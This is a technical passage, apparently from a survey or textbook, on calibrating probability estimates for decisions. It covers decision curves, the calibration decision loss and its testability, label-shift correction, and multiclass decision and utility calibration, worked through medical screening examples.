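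A model can be calibrated on the whole population while it overestimates the risk of some groups and underestimates that of others. To address this unfairness, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a related approach, multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration in each of a large collection of subgroups that may overlap. In most of the cases it tested, *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found subgroup miscalibration that the whole-population figures did not show. But it also found that plain isotonic regression was hard to beat, and that subgroup measures were mostly noise unless they accounted for the uncertainty in each subgroup's figure.

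Fine-tuning and stacking can change how an estimate depends on any feature. In the hate-speech experiments, fine-tuning replaced a network's last layer with a logistic regression on the network's internal representation of each text. Stacking trained a separate model on that representation and the original estimate. Both methods fit many parameters, so they need a large enough sample of labelled cases from the population in which the model will be used. When they fail, the decision loss is low on the cases used for fitting and much higher on new ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues warn that post-training sometimes makes a model worse, and advise re-estimating both parts of the excess risk afterwards.

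### When the class proportions change

A model can also become miscalibrated because the population has changed. If only the proportions of the classes differ, a simple correction needs no labelled data. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of class 1 for a case are the base-rate odds times the ratio P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0). Suppose the base rate changes from π to π′ while the features keep the same distribution within each class. The ratio stays the same, so the new posterior η′ satisfies

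η′ / (1 − η′) = η / (1 − η) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose the screening programme moves to a region where 5 percent of people are ill instead of 14 percent. The base-rate odds fall from 0.163 to 0.053, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.323. In group B, the true probability falls from 0.15 to 0.054, below the threshold of 0.1. In group C, it falls from 0.30 to 0.12, still above the threshold. If the programme kept using the old probabilities, even if they had been exact in the old region, it would recall group B unnecessarily, at an average excess risk of 0.14 per person across the whole population. It could avoid this by correcting the probabilities, or by raising the threshold on the old ones to 0.26.

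*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the correction does not change the size of an existing error in the log odds, though it may increase or decrease the error in the probability.

If the new base rate is unknown, it can be estimated from unlabelled cases in the new population. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker start from the old base rate and average the model's estimates over the new cases. They take this average as the new base rate, correct every estimate for it, average again, and repeat until the average converges. In the screening programme, if the model's estimates were the exact posteriors for the old population, the first average would be 0.115 and further rounds would bring it down to 0.05.

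In one experiment, a neural network trained on artificial data with equal classes was applied to samples in which only 10 percent belonged to class 1. Correcting its outputs with an estimated base rate of 14.7 percent raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 percent, compared with 94.0 percent with the true base rate. The method needs reasonably good probability estimates to begin with. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that many classifiers are overconfident and need recalibrating first.

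The correction fails if the distribution of features within a class changes. For example, ill people in the new region might seek care earlier, with milder signs. A modest number of labelled cases from that region would be enough to detect this, because the corrected estimates would still differ from the observed frequencies.

When one class is rare, analysts often balance the classes in the training data. A model trained on such data overestimates the probability of the rare class. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that balancing caused strong overestimation in logistic regression without improving the separation of the classes, and warned that this overestimation could lead to overtreatment.

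How well miscalibration can be repaired depends on how the classes were balanced. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, reports that the odds correction works after undersampling, which deletes cases of the common class, but not after SMOTE, which creates artificial cases of the rare class and so changes the distribution of features within it. Liu writes that Platt scaling or isotonic regression "eliminates the damage", but the reported reduction in ECE was at most 66 percent. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration couldn't always undo the miscalibration.

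Even successful recalibration may only undo the harm done by balancing the training data. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* tested models of late arrival among stroke patients at a second hospital. Recalibrating a logistic regression trained on data balanced with SMOTE, using outcomes from the second hospital, reduced its squared error from 0.180 to 0.123. The same kind of model trained without SMOTE had an error of 0.122 before any recalibration.

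## Judging a posterior when the costs are uncertain or unknown

Comparing models by the average loss of their decisions requires a loss table, and often nobody can supply one. A clinic may know only that a missed illness is between 4 and 13 times as bad as an unnecessary test. A company that sells probability estimates may know nothing about its customers' losses. If the losses lie in a known range, we only need to check the decisions at each decision threshold implied by that range. If they could be anything, we can ask for the most any user could lose by trusting the estimates, but we can't determine this from a finite dataset without first restricting the question.

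### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers often describe the quality of decisions at a threshold t by their net benefit,

NB(t) = TP − FP × t / (1 − t).

TP is the share of all cases that belong to class 1 and get action 1, and FP is the share that belong to class 0 and get action 1. Since t / (1 − t) equals F/M, the formula converts false alarms into an equivalent number of detected cases. It holds the same information as the average loss. With π as the base rate, the share of misses is π − TP, so the average loss is M(π − TP) + F × FP, and hence

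NB(t) = π − (average loss) / M.

At the screening programme's threshold of 0.1, the model recalls groups C and D. TP is 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.085 and FP is 0.115, so the net benefit is 0.085 − 0.115/9 = 0.072. This is equivalent to finding 72 ill people per 1,000 screened with no false alarms.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, next to the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero. The table gives points on the curves for the screening programme, including the Bayes rule, which a real programme couldn't calculate.

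| Threshold | Loss of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Model | Recall everyone | Recall no one | Bayes rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 13.3 | 0.102 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.102 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.089 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.056 | −0.075 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.008 | −0.433 | 0 | 0.033 |
| 0.85 | 0.18 | −0.017 | −4.733 | 0 | 0 |

If the programme knows only that a miss is between 4 and 13 times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold lies between about 0.07 and 0.20. The model beats both defaults throughout that range, so the programme can choose it over them without knowing the exact ratio. When the curves of two models cross inside the range, the choice depends on which part of the range matters more. A proper loss that puts weight only on those thresholds then reduces each curve to one number.

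Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, expresses the comparisons with the defaults in terms of observed frequencies. A model beats treating no one exactly when the frequency of class 1 among the people it selects for treatment is above t. It beats treating everyone exactly when the frequency among the people it leaves untreated is below t. At the threshold of 0.1, 42.5 percent of the people whom the screening programme recalls are ill, compared with 6.9 percent of those it sends home, so the model passes both tests. The tests don't detect that it wrongly sends group B home, because each test averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, and group A's low risk keeps the average among those sent home below 0.1 despite group B's high risk.

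### How miscalibration changes net benefit

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, used simulated data to study how different types of miscalibration affect net benefit. A model that overestimates risk can do worse than treating no one when the threshold is above the base rate, and one that underestimates risk can do worse than treating everyone when the threshold is below it.

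Both failures can occur in the screening programme. At a threshold of 0.85, the programme recalls group D because the model's estimate is 0.95, but the true probability is 0.80 and the net benefit is negative. The opposite failure would occur if every estimate were a quarter of the true probability and the threshold were 0.1. The programme would then recall only group D, and 10.5 percent of the people it sent home would be ill. Its net benefit would be 0.039, which is lower than the 0.044 from recalling everyone.

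Either failure can result from estimates that are too extreme, but not from estimates that are too close to the base rate. With such estimates and a threshold above the base rate, anyone whose estimate reaches the threshold belongs to a group whose true frequency is higher still. Treating that person is therefore right, and the model does at least as well as treating no one. By the reverse argument, when the threshold is below the base rate, the model does at least as well as treating everyone.

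*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that a model with an increasing calibration curve has the highest net benefit that recalibration can achieve at a given threshold if and only if it is calibrated at that threshold. A user with a range of thresholds therefore needs good calibration only within that range. Miscalibration that two models share may also matter little when choosing between them. In the data of *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, poor calibration in individual groups of patients lowered each model's net benefit but had little effect on the differences between models.

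### Misjudging the costs

Suppose a user knows the posterior exactly but misjudges the costs, and so applies a threshold s instead of the correct t*. The user takes action 1 when η ≥ s. Adding t* − s to every probability and then applying the correct threshold would produce the same decisions. Misjudging the costs therefore does exactly the same damage as shifting every estimate by a constant:

excess risk = (F + M) E[ |η(X) − t*| · 1{η(X) lies between s and t*} ].

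This is at most (F + M) |s − t*|, and much smaller if few cases lie near the threshold. Under the margin condition, it is at most (F + M) C |s − t*|^(1+α).

If the screening programme assumed that a miss was only 4 times as bad as a false alarm, it would use a threshold of 0.2. Even with perfect probabilities, it would then send group B home, at an excess risk of 0.15, the same as from the model's estimation error. But with perfect probabilities, any ratio between about 6 and 48 leads to the Bayes decision in all four groups, so a rough idea of the costs is enough. An error in the costs can also cancel an error in the probabilities. If the programme used the model's estimates and put the ratio at 12, its threshold would be 0.077, and it would correctly recall group B, whose estimated probability is 0.08.

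Labelled data can show errors in the estimated probabilities but not in the costs. Hoessly warns that a net benefit calculation is arbitrary if the threshold is not based on the real harms and benefits of the action.

When costs differ between cases, calibration on the whole population is not enough. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, shows that expected-utility calculations match the total utility received if the predictions are calibrated within each set of cases that have the same stakes. Suppose a bank's model gives a 4 percent chance of fraud to equal numbers of $10 and $1,000 payments, while the true rates are 6 and 2 percent. The estimate is calibrated overall. But with Elkan's figures, the bank's threshold for refusing a $1,000 payment is 3.8 percent, so it refuses all of the $1,000 payments and loses an average of $18.80 more on each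 than if it had approved them.

### Measuring miscalibration for every possible user

When the costs are unknown, a common approach is to measure the expected calibration error, the average distance between estimates and observed frequencies:

ECE = E|c(η̂(X)) − η̂(X)|,

where c is the calibration curve. In the screening model it is 0.066. The ECE says nothing directly about decisions, so Hu and Wu proposed the calibration decision loss (CDL) in 2024. Take any decision problem in which every payoff lies between 0 and 1. Someone who trusts the estimates earns a certain average payoff. Someone who knows the calibration curve can reinterpret each estimate p as c(p) and may earn more. The CDL is the largest possible gain from reinterpretation over all such problems, with any number of actions. In the terms used for recalibration, it is the part of the excess risk due to miscalibration, in the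 decision problem where that part is largest.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, present a proof that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 ECE.

The upper bound also follows from the earlier bound for any loss table. With c(p) in place of the posterior, trusting an estimate p raises expected loss by at most half the spread S times the L1 error 2|p − c(p)|. Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every difference d_y lies between −1 and 1, so S is at most 2 and the increase is at most 2|p − c(p)|. Averaging over all estimates gives a bound of 2 ECE for every such decision problem, including the worst one.

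To prove the lower bound, we only need one problem in which the gain is at least ECE². Suppose the decision-maker announces a number a between 0 and 1 and receives 1 − (a − y)². Someone who trusts the estimate announces p, while the best reinterpretation is to announce c(p). The gain is E[(p − c(p))²], which is at least the square of the average distance between p and c(p), or ECE².

The two bounds can be far apart. With an ECE of 0.05, the CDL may be anywhere from about 0.0025 to 0.10, and simple examples come close to both ends:

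- **A constant estimate.** A model gives every case a probability of 1/2, while the true probability is 1/2 + ε. The user earns 1 for guessing the class correctly and 0 otherwise. If the user breaks the tie in favour of class 0, the average payoff is 1/2 − ε, compared with 1/2 + ε for guessing class 1. The gain is 2ε, or twice the ECE.
- **A small uniform shift.** The estimates are spread evenly between ε and 1, and each is too high by ε. The ECE is again ε. At any threshold, though, the shift changes the action for a share of only about ε of the cases, and the true frequencies in those cases are on average ε/2 from the threshold. The CDL is at most ε² / (1 − ε).

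For ε = 0.05, these are 0.10 and 0.0026. They differ because every case in the constant example lies near the same threshold, while only a few cases in the shifted example lie near any one threshold. The margin condition limits this same concentration of cases near a threshold.

The screening model's CDL is between 0.041 and 0.045. The worst-case decision problem has a threshold just below 0.45, so the user recalls group C, whose estimated probability is 0.45 but whose true probability is 0.30. With the programme's own costs, divided by 9 to fit the scale, the excess risk is only 0.017. A small CDL means low excess risk for every user, though a large CDL may come from a decision problem that nobody faces.

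### Why a sample can't reveal the CDL

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes perfectly calibrated estimates spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, so the true CDL is zero. In any sample, however, all the estimates are different, so a reinterpretation can map each one to its own outcome, 0 or 1, and achieve a squared error of zero. The original estimates have an average squared error of about 0.24, so the CDL calculated from a sample of any size is about 0.24 or more.

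A better calculation wouldn't help. Suppose the true frequency at each estimate were exactly 0 or 1, in an erratic pattern that matched the estimates only on average over neighbouring values. The CDL would be large, but the sample would look the same as one from calibrated estimates until some estimate occurred twice. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove that no method can distinguish the two situations from a finite sample when estimates can take any value.

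The ECE has the same problem, and it can also jump when the estimates barely change. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, half the cases always belong to class 0 and the other half always belong to class 1. A model that gives every case a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero. If it instead gives 0.499 to the cases of class 0 and 0.501 to those of class 1, the ECE rises to 0.499, although the estimates have become more informative. Binning the estimates doesn't fix this, because the measured ECE then depends on the number of bins. An even number of equal-width bins puts a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two groups and gives an ECE close to 0.5, while an odd number puts both groups in the middle bin and gives an ECE of zero.

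### Three compromises

In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) describe a conflict between two requirements for a calibration measure. A measure is actionable if a small value limits the loss from trusting the estimates, and testable if a finite sample is enough to estimate it. No measure can fully meet both requirements.

**Monotone reinterpretations.** Rossellini and colleagues limit the comparison to reinterpretations that never reverse the order of two estimates. For each interval of estimates, they add up the differences between outcomes and estimates inside it and divide by the total number of cases. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute result. In the screening model, the worst interval contains groups C and D, and the cutoff error is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.030. No monotone reinterpretation can gain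 more than twice the cutoff error in any decision problem on the CDL's scale. With n cases, the sampling error is of order n^(−1/2), as for an ordinary average.

The measure can miss gains from a reinterpretation that changes the order of the estimates. It does account for systematic overconfidence and underconfidence, contrary to an objection by Bairaktari and colleagues, because correcting these errors moves estimates towards or away from the middle without changing their order. Platt scaling with a positive slope is one such correction.

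**Other restricted families.** Gopalan and colleagues extend the idea to any family of reinterpretations that meets mild conditions. Each reinterpretation sends some set of estimates above a given threshold, and the sampling error depends on how complicated that set can be. If it always consists of at most r intervals, the error is of order √(r/n), apart from logarithmic factors. The analyst must choose r in advance, and a larger r covers more kinds of miscalibration but requires more data.

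Smoothness cannot replace this restriction. Gopalan and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough to estimate the CDL for the family of all reinterpretations whose slope is at most 1. Such a function can't change abruptly, but it can oscillate slightly around a threshold, which is enough to assign almost any pattern of actions.

**Rounding before acting.** Bairaktari and colleagues keep all reinterpretations but have the user round estimates to multiples of 1/m before acting. Many cases then share each value, so their outcome frequencies can be measured. An older version applies the ECE to the rounded estimates. Rounding adds an error of about 1/m, and sampling n cases adds about √(m/n). The total error is smallest when m ≈ n^(1/3), where it is of order n^(−1/3).

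Their soft-binned measure, published in May 2026, improves on this rate. It rounds each estimate up or down at random, with probabilities that leave its average unchanged, then approximates the CDL of the rounded estimates and subtracts an allowance for the rounding. It sets m to the power of 2 that minimizes the larger of this result and 1/m. The sampling error is of order n^(−1/2) times a power of log n. The improvement is possible because, when the estimates are nearly calibrated, most bins are too far from any one threshold for their errors to change the action there.

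If the measure is at most α, a user who rounds in the same way loses at most 4α by trusting the rounded estimates. For α = 0.05, the grid has steps of 1/32, so an estimate of 0.08 is rounded to 0.0625 with probability 0.44 and to 0.094 with probability 0.56. The bound on the loss is 0.20, which is large when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

| Measure | Reinterpretations covered | Sampling error, ignoring logarithms | Price |
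|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | All | Does not shrink | No finite sample is enough |
| Cutoff calibration error | Monotone | n^(−1/2) | Misses gains from reordering |
| CDL for r intervals | Those in the family | √(r/n) | Choice of r in advance |
| Binned ECE | All | n^(−1/3) | The user must round; slow rate |
| Soft-binned CDL | All | n^(−1/2) | The user must round; factor of 4 |

Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the sampling error to 0.01 takes 10,000 cases if the error shrinks as n^(−1/2) and a million if it shrinks as n^(−1/3). Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that no measure with their kind of guarantee can have an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). If the outcomes are fair coin tosses and every estimate is 1/2, the frequency in a sample of n tosses typically differs from 1/2 by about n^(−1/2), and someone betting on the tosses would have regret of the same order from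 a wrong guess.

Their experiments give only modest support for the soft-binned measure over the cutoff error. The soft-binned measure had the smallest standard deviation of the measures they compared in three of four simulated settings. But its values were also smaller, and relative to their averages, the cutoff error varied less in two of the four settings. When they reversed a model's predictions, so that it ranked cases backwards, the cutoff error no longer tracked the actual loss from trusting the estimates, while the soft-binned measure tracked it moderately well. This fault is unusual, and a simple check of the model's ranking would expose it.

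*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes rankECE as another measure that is both testable and actionable. The impossibility result also applies to rankECE, so its guarantee can't cover every reinterpretation for users who act on the raw estimates.

### Comparisons that go beyond the estimate

All these measures leave out grouping loss, because they compare a model's estimates only with recalibrated versions of the same estimates. The base-rate predictor, for example, has an ECE and a CDL of zero, but its excess risk at the screening programme's costs is 0.40, compared with 0.15 for the miscalibrated model.

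U-calibration replaces the reinterpretation with a simpler benchmark. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) considers a forecaster who makes T predictions in sequence for users with unknown payoffs. The U-calibration error is the forecaster's largest total regret under any bounded proper loss, relative to the best constant forecast. For a user with two actions, this benchmark is the better of the two defaults on a decision curve. At a threshold of 0.85, the screening model does worse than the default of recalling no one.

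Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the average regret of every user goes to zero exactly when the U-calibration error grows more slowly than T. Doing well on one proper loss, such as squared error, doesn't guarantee this, and calibration isn't necessary for it. Their forecasting method keeps the error to order √T even if the outcomes respond to earlier forecasts. According to Gopalan and Hu, no method can guarantee this for the total ECE, which must grow at least as fast as about T^0.54 in the worst case. Hu and Wu's method achieves √T log T for the CDL, so protecting users' decisions is easier than matching every frequency. But a forecaster who always announced the correct base rate would have no U-calibration error, so this benchmark doesn't detect grouping loss.

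Omniprediction adds a comparison with rules that use the features. It is defined relative to a class of rules, such as all short decision trees, and a family of losses. A model is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the family, acting on its estimates gives an expected loss at most a small ε above that of the best rule in the class for that loss. The best rule may differ between losses, but the model's estimates cannot depend on the loss.

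In the online shop's case, each split alone does worse than the other at some threshold. The larger model that used both splits does at least as well as either of them at every threshold, so it is an omnipredictor for the class of rules that use a single split, although its own decisions depend on both. Gopalan and Hu explain that multicalibration guarantees omniprediction if the collection of subgroups is rich enough. The guarantee is only relative to the chosen class, so an omnipredictor may still have a large grouping loss if no rule in the class uses a feature that matters.

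Gopalan and colleagues apply the same idea to recalibration, with monotone reinterpretations as the class. Isotonic regression minimises only squared error, but they prove that, given enough data, it produces a single reinterpretation that is nearly as good as the best monotone one for every bounded proper loss. Someone who recalibrates a model for unknown users therefore doesn't need to guess their costs.

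### Ranking two models for every user

A provider often faces the simpler question of which of two models to offer. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines the informativeness gap of model 1 over model 2 as the largest advantage in average payoff that model 1 gives in any decision problem, when users trust the estimates. The definition limits the scale by requiring that each action's payoffs under the two classes differ by at most 1. If the gap is zero, no user would do better with model 1.

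Their formula for the gap turns out to be a comparison of decision curves. In the notation used here, it is

gap = 2 × max over t of (1 − t) [NB₁(t) − NB₂(t)].

The factor 1 − t converts net benefit into a loss with F + M = 1, and the 2 appears because F + M can be as large as 2 on their scale. So although the definition allows any number of actions, the largest advantage always occurs in a problem with two actions.

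The screening model's gap over the base-rate predictor is 0.114, at a threshold of 0.14. The base-rate predictor's gap over the screening model is 0.015, at a threshold just below 0.95, where the screening model recalls group D unnecessarily. Neither model is better for everyone, but the screening model's possible gain is much larger than its possible loss. The comparison includes grouping loss as well as miscalibration, because it uses the payoffs that each model actually produces.

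The gap is also testable, because estimating it requires a search over thresholds, while the CDL requires a search over every possible reinterpretation. A provider can therefore compare two models, or one model before and after recalibration, without first measuring how well calibrated either is.

Feng and colleagues did this with six recalibration methods on four language models that forecast weather and Bitcoin prices. Several widely used methods made the forecasts less useful by this measure on a substantial share of the tasks, even where they reduced the ECE. Adding a penalty for lost usefulness to the recalibration objective reduced this loss, most clearly for temperature scaling, which divides every log odds by a single fitted number.

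## Decisions among more than two classes

With two classes, an estimate is a single number, and an error does harm only when it moves that number across a threshold. With more classes, the estimate is a list of probabilities, and the thresholds become borders between decisions in a space with more dimensions. A model can estimate the probability of the most likely class exactly and still put a case on the wrong side of a border because of a small error in the probability of a rare class.

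### One region for each action

With J classes, an estimate is a vector q of J probabilities that add up to 1. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. It is the segment from 0 to 1 for two classes and a triangle for three, with one corner for certainty about each class.

The expected loss of an action is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so action a is at least as good as action b when

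Σ_y q_y [L(y, a) − L(y, b)] ≤ 0.

The vectors that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a flat border, which is a straight line in the triangle. Action a is optimal where the inequality holds against every other action. This region is convex, meaning that any mixture of two of its vectors also lies in it. A table with K actions therefore divides the simplex into at most K convex regions, plus one more if the table allows abstaining. An error in the estimate changes the action only if the true and estimated vectors lie in different regions.

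A clinic sees patients who each have a muscle strain, acid reflux or a rare serious disease. Discharging a patient incurs a loss of 50 if they have the serious disease and 0 otherwise, while testing incurs a loss of 0.5 in every case. Testing therefore has the lower expected loss when the probability of the serious disease exceeds 0.5/50 = 0.01.

One patient's true class probabilities are 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, and the model estimates them as 0.80, 0.196 and 0.004. The true expected loss of discharge is 50 × 0.02 = 1.00, but the estimated loss is 0.20, which is less than the loss from testing. The plug-in rule therefore discharges the patient, with an excess risk of 0.50. The L1 error is only 0.032, but the earlier bound allows an excess risk of up to 0.80 for an error of that size.

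If the model had instead estimated 0.30, 0.68 and 0.02, the L1 error would have been 1.00, about 30 times as large, but the clinic would have correctly ordered the test. That error shifts probability between two harmless conditions and so moves the estimate parallel to the border.

### Why calibrating the top class is not enough

The usual check on a model with many classes covers only the top class, the one with the highest estimated probability. Among cases where that probability is 0.80, the top class should be the true one 80 percent of the time. The clinic's model can pass this check perfectly while estimating the risk of the serious disease at a fifth of its true value.

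*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows that this check protects decisions in which the user either names a class or declines to answer, with the same loss for every wrong name and a fixed loss for declining. Only the chance that the top class is right matters in these decisions. The clinic's decision is different because its losses depend on which of the less likely diseases the patient might have.

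A stricter check tests the calibration of each class separately. It would reveal the clinic's error, because 2 percent of the patients with an estimate of 0.004 would have the serious disease. But it can miss errors in the combined probability of several classes. Suppose a drug works against diseases A and B but not against C or D. Giving it needlessly incurs a loss of 1, and withholding it from someone who needs it incurs a loss of 2, so giving the drug is the better choice when the combined probability of A and B is above 1/3. The table describes four equally large groups of patients.

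| Group | Estimates for A, B, C, D | True probabilities | A or B, estimated | A or B, true | Plug-in decision | Bayes decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.05, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Give | Withhold |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.25, 0.05, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Give | Withhold |
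| 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Give | Give |

The estimates for each class are calibrated. For example, the estimated probability of disease A is 0.1 in both groups 1 and 2, and the true probabilities, 0.15 and 0.05, average 0.1. Yet the plug-in rule gives the drug needlessly to half the patients. Its average loss is 0.575, compared with 0.525 for the Bayes rule and the 0.50 expected from the model's estimates.

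### Why full calibration needs so much data

Full calibration, where the class frequencies match the whole estimated vector, would rule this out, but the number of vectors to check grows quickly with the number of classes. With two classes and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 11 vectors. To keep the total rounding error over all the classes roughly constant, the steps have to shrink to 0.04 for five classes, which gives 23,751 vectors, and to 0.02 for ten, which gives about 12.6 billion.

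No method avoids this growth in general. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) cites a 2024 proof by Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum that the number of cases needed to measure a model's distance from the nearest fully calibrated one grows exponentially with the number of classes.

### Decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the number of actions. A user with K actions only needs to know which of K regions the estimate falls in, however many classes there are. A model is decision calibrated for K actions if, for any two loss tables L and L′ with K actions, the average loss under L that its estimates predict equals the actual average when a user chooses actions by applying the plug-in rule to L′.

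This gives the user two guarantees:

- **Accurate loss estimates.** Taking L′ = L, the plug-in rule's predicted average loss is its actual average loss. A hospital can budget for it before any outcomes are known.
- **No gain from second-guessing.** Acting as though the losses were different never lowers the average loss. The plug-in rule for L has the lowest predicted loss under L, and for all these rules the predicted and actual losses agree.

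The drug example violates both. The predicted loss is too low by 0.075. A doctor who pretended the two errors had equal losses would use a threshold of 0.5, treat only group 4, and lower the average loss to 0.525.

An equivalent condition is easier to test. Whenever a loss table would divide the simplex into K regions, the average estimate in each region must match the class frequencies there. The drug example fails this condition because the region where the rule withholds the drug contains only group 1, whose estimates for A and B are both too low by 0.05.

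Decision calibration for K actions is much weaker than full calibration, but it is just as useful to a user with one loss table. The user can group the estimates into regions by the action they lead to, then replace each estimate with the average for its region. The new estimates take at most K different values and are fully calibrated. They lead to the same decisions as the original estimates because the regions are convex.

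### Achieving it

Zhao and colleagues' recalibration algorithm starts from any trained model and a set of labelled cases:

1. Find the cut into K regions with the largest total error, where each region contributes its share of cases times the length of its average error vector.
2. If the total is at most a tolerance ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, add each region's average error to all the estimates in it, and return to the first step.

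In the drug example with K = 2, several cuts tie for the largest error. If the algorithm first separates group 1 from the rest and then group 4, the estimated probability of A or B in groups 2 and 3 falls from 0.40 to 0.37 and then to 0.32. This last value is just below the threshold, and all four decisions are right.

Every correction lowers the mean squared error, so recalibrating cannot make the estimates less accurate on the cases used. Zhao and colleagues prove that each round reduces the error by at least ε²/K, where K is the number of actions, but the reduction is in fact at least ε² because the regions' shares add up to 1. The algorithm therefore needs at most 2/ε² rounds for any number of actions. With J classes and n cases, the sampling error is of order K^(3/2) J / √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of classes therefore quadruples the data required, which is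 much slower than exponential growth.

Finding the worst cut is harder. Hegazy and colleagues cite another result by Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, that the computation becomes intractable as the number of classes grows, even for two actions. Zhao and colleagues blur the borders and search by gradient descent, which works in practice but may miss the worst cut.

They tested the method on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images in seven categories, using a network that was about 90 percent accurate and 500 random loss tables with three actions each. About five rounds of recalibration reduced the gap between predicted and actual loss by more than Dirichlet recalibration did, a standard method that adjusts whole probability vectors. Accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points, but the average decision loss improved only slightly. On ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000 classes, recalibrating with 40,000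 images also reduced the gap, though by less and with more overfitting, and accuracy rose by 0.30 points. Random tables seldom resemble the clinic's, where one rare class accounts for almost all the loss, so these averages are weak evidence about such cases.

A small tolerance can still allow a large error in the predicted loss, because Zhao and colleagues measure the gap relative to the size of the loss table. They compute this size by taking, for each action, the square root of the sum of its squared losses over the classes. For the clinic the size is 50, so a tolerance of ε = 0.01 allows the predicted loss to be wrong by 0.50, which equals the loss assigned to a test.

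Even perfect decision calibration constrains only averages over the population. It ensures that a decision maker can't lower their average loss by acting as if the losses were different, whereas the calibration decision loss covers every reinterpretation of the estimates. Decision calibration also doesn't limit the grouping loss, since a predictor that always outputs the base rates is decision calibrated.

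### Utility calibration

Hegazy and colleagues drop the comparison between actions and test only whether users get what the model leads them to expect. Let u be the utility a user actually receives for a case, on a scale from −1 to 1, and v the utility the estimates predict for it. The utility calibration error is the cutoff calibration error with u in place of the outcome and v in place of the estimate:

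max over intervals I of | E[(u − v) · 1{v in I}] |.

For a known utility function, this reduces a problem with any number of classes to comparing two numbers per case. The sampling error is still of order n^(−1/2), whatever the number of classes. If someone accepts or declines cases by comparing v with a fixed level, the cutoff error also still limits the gain from monotone reinterpretations.

A low utility calibration error does not show that the user chose the right action. Suppose the clinic's model gives a probability of 0.03 to patients whose true risk of the serious disease is 0.004. The clinic tests them all, and the loss is 0.50 per patient, exactly as predicted. Utility calibration is therefore perfect, but discharging them would have led to an average loss of only 0.20. Decision calibration would detect the mistake, because it also checks the predicted loss of the action not taken.

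When the utility function is unknown, searching for the worst one is again intractable for rich families of utilities, so Hegazy and colleagues draw many utility functions at random and plot the distribution of the errors. For smaller families they compute the worst case directly. The table shows their results for an image classifier on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The last column gives the largest error over two simple families of utilities. The first family rewards the user if the true class is a particular one, and the second if it is among the model's highest-ranked few.

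| Method | Squared error | Top-class calibration error | Largest utility calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.216 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| Vector scaling | 0.227 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.228 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| Dirichlet recalibration | 0.213 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Hegazy and colleagues' method | 0.216 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Vector scaling, which adjusts each class's score separately, has a higher top-class error than temperature scaling but a lower utility error. Hegazy and colleagues' own method repeatedly corrects the worst interval, much as Zhao and colleagues' algorithm corrects the worst cut. It has the lowest errors in the last two columns, but they tuned it on the same two families of utilities, which gives it an advantage in the final column.

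The reversals were larger in the random draws. Vector scaling did best for utilities that depend on the rank of the true class, and worst for utilities that assign a fixed value to each class. In several of the other experiments, recalibration made the distribution of errors worse. A provider who knows roughly how users will use the estimates should therefore test on utilities that match those uses.

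The proven bound on sampling error is too loose to certify the utility calibration errors in the table. With the 15,000 test images, the bound is about 0.17 at 95 percent confidence, which is larger than the largest calibration error in the table, 0.124. The results varied by far less than 0.17 over ten random splits of the data.

### Losses that are not linear in the outcome

With a finite list of classes, expected loss is linear in the probabilities. When the outcome is a quantity, such as the return on an investment, and the model predicts only its average, that average may not be enough to calculate the expected loss. A sure loss of 5 and an even chance of losing 0 or 10 have the same average, but a risk-averse investor prefers the sure loss.

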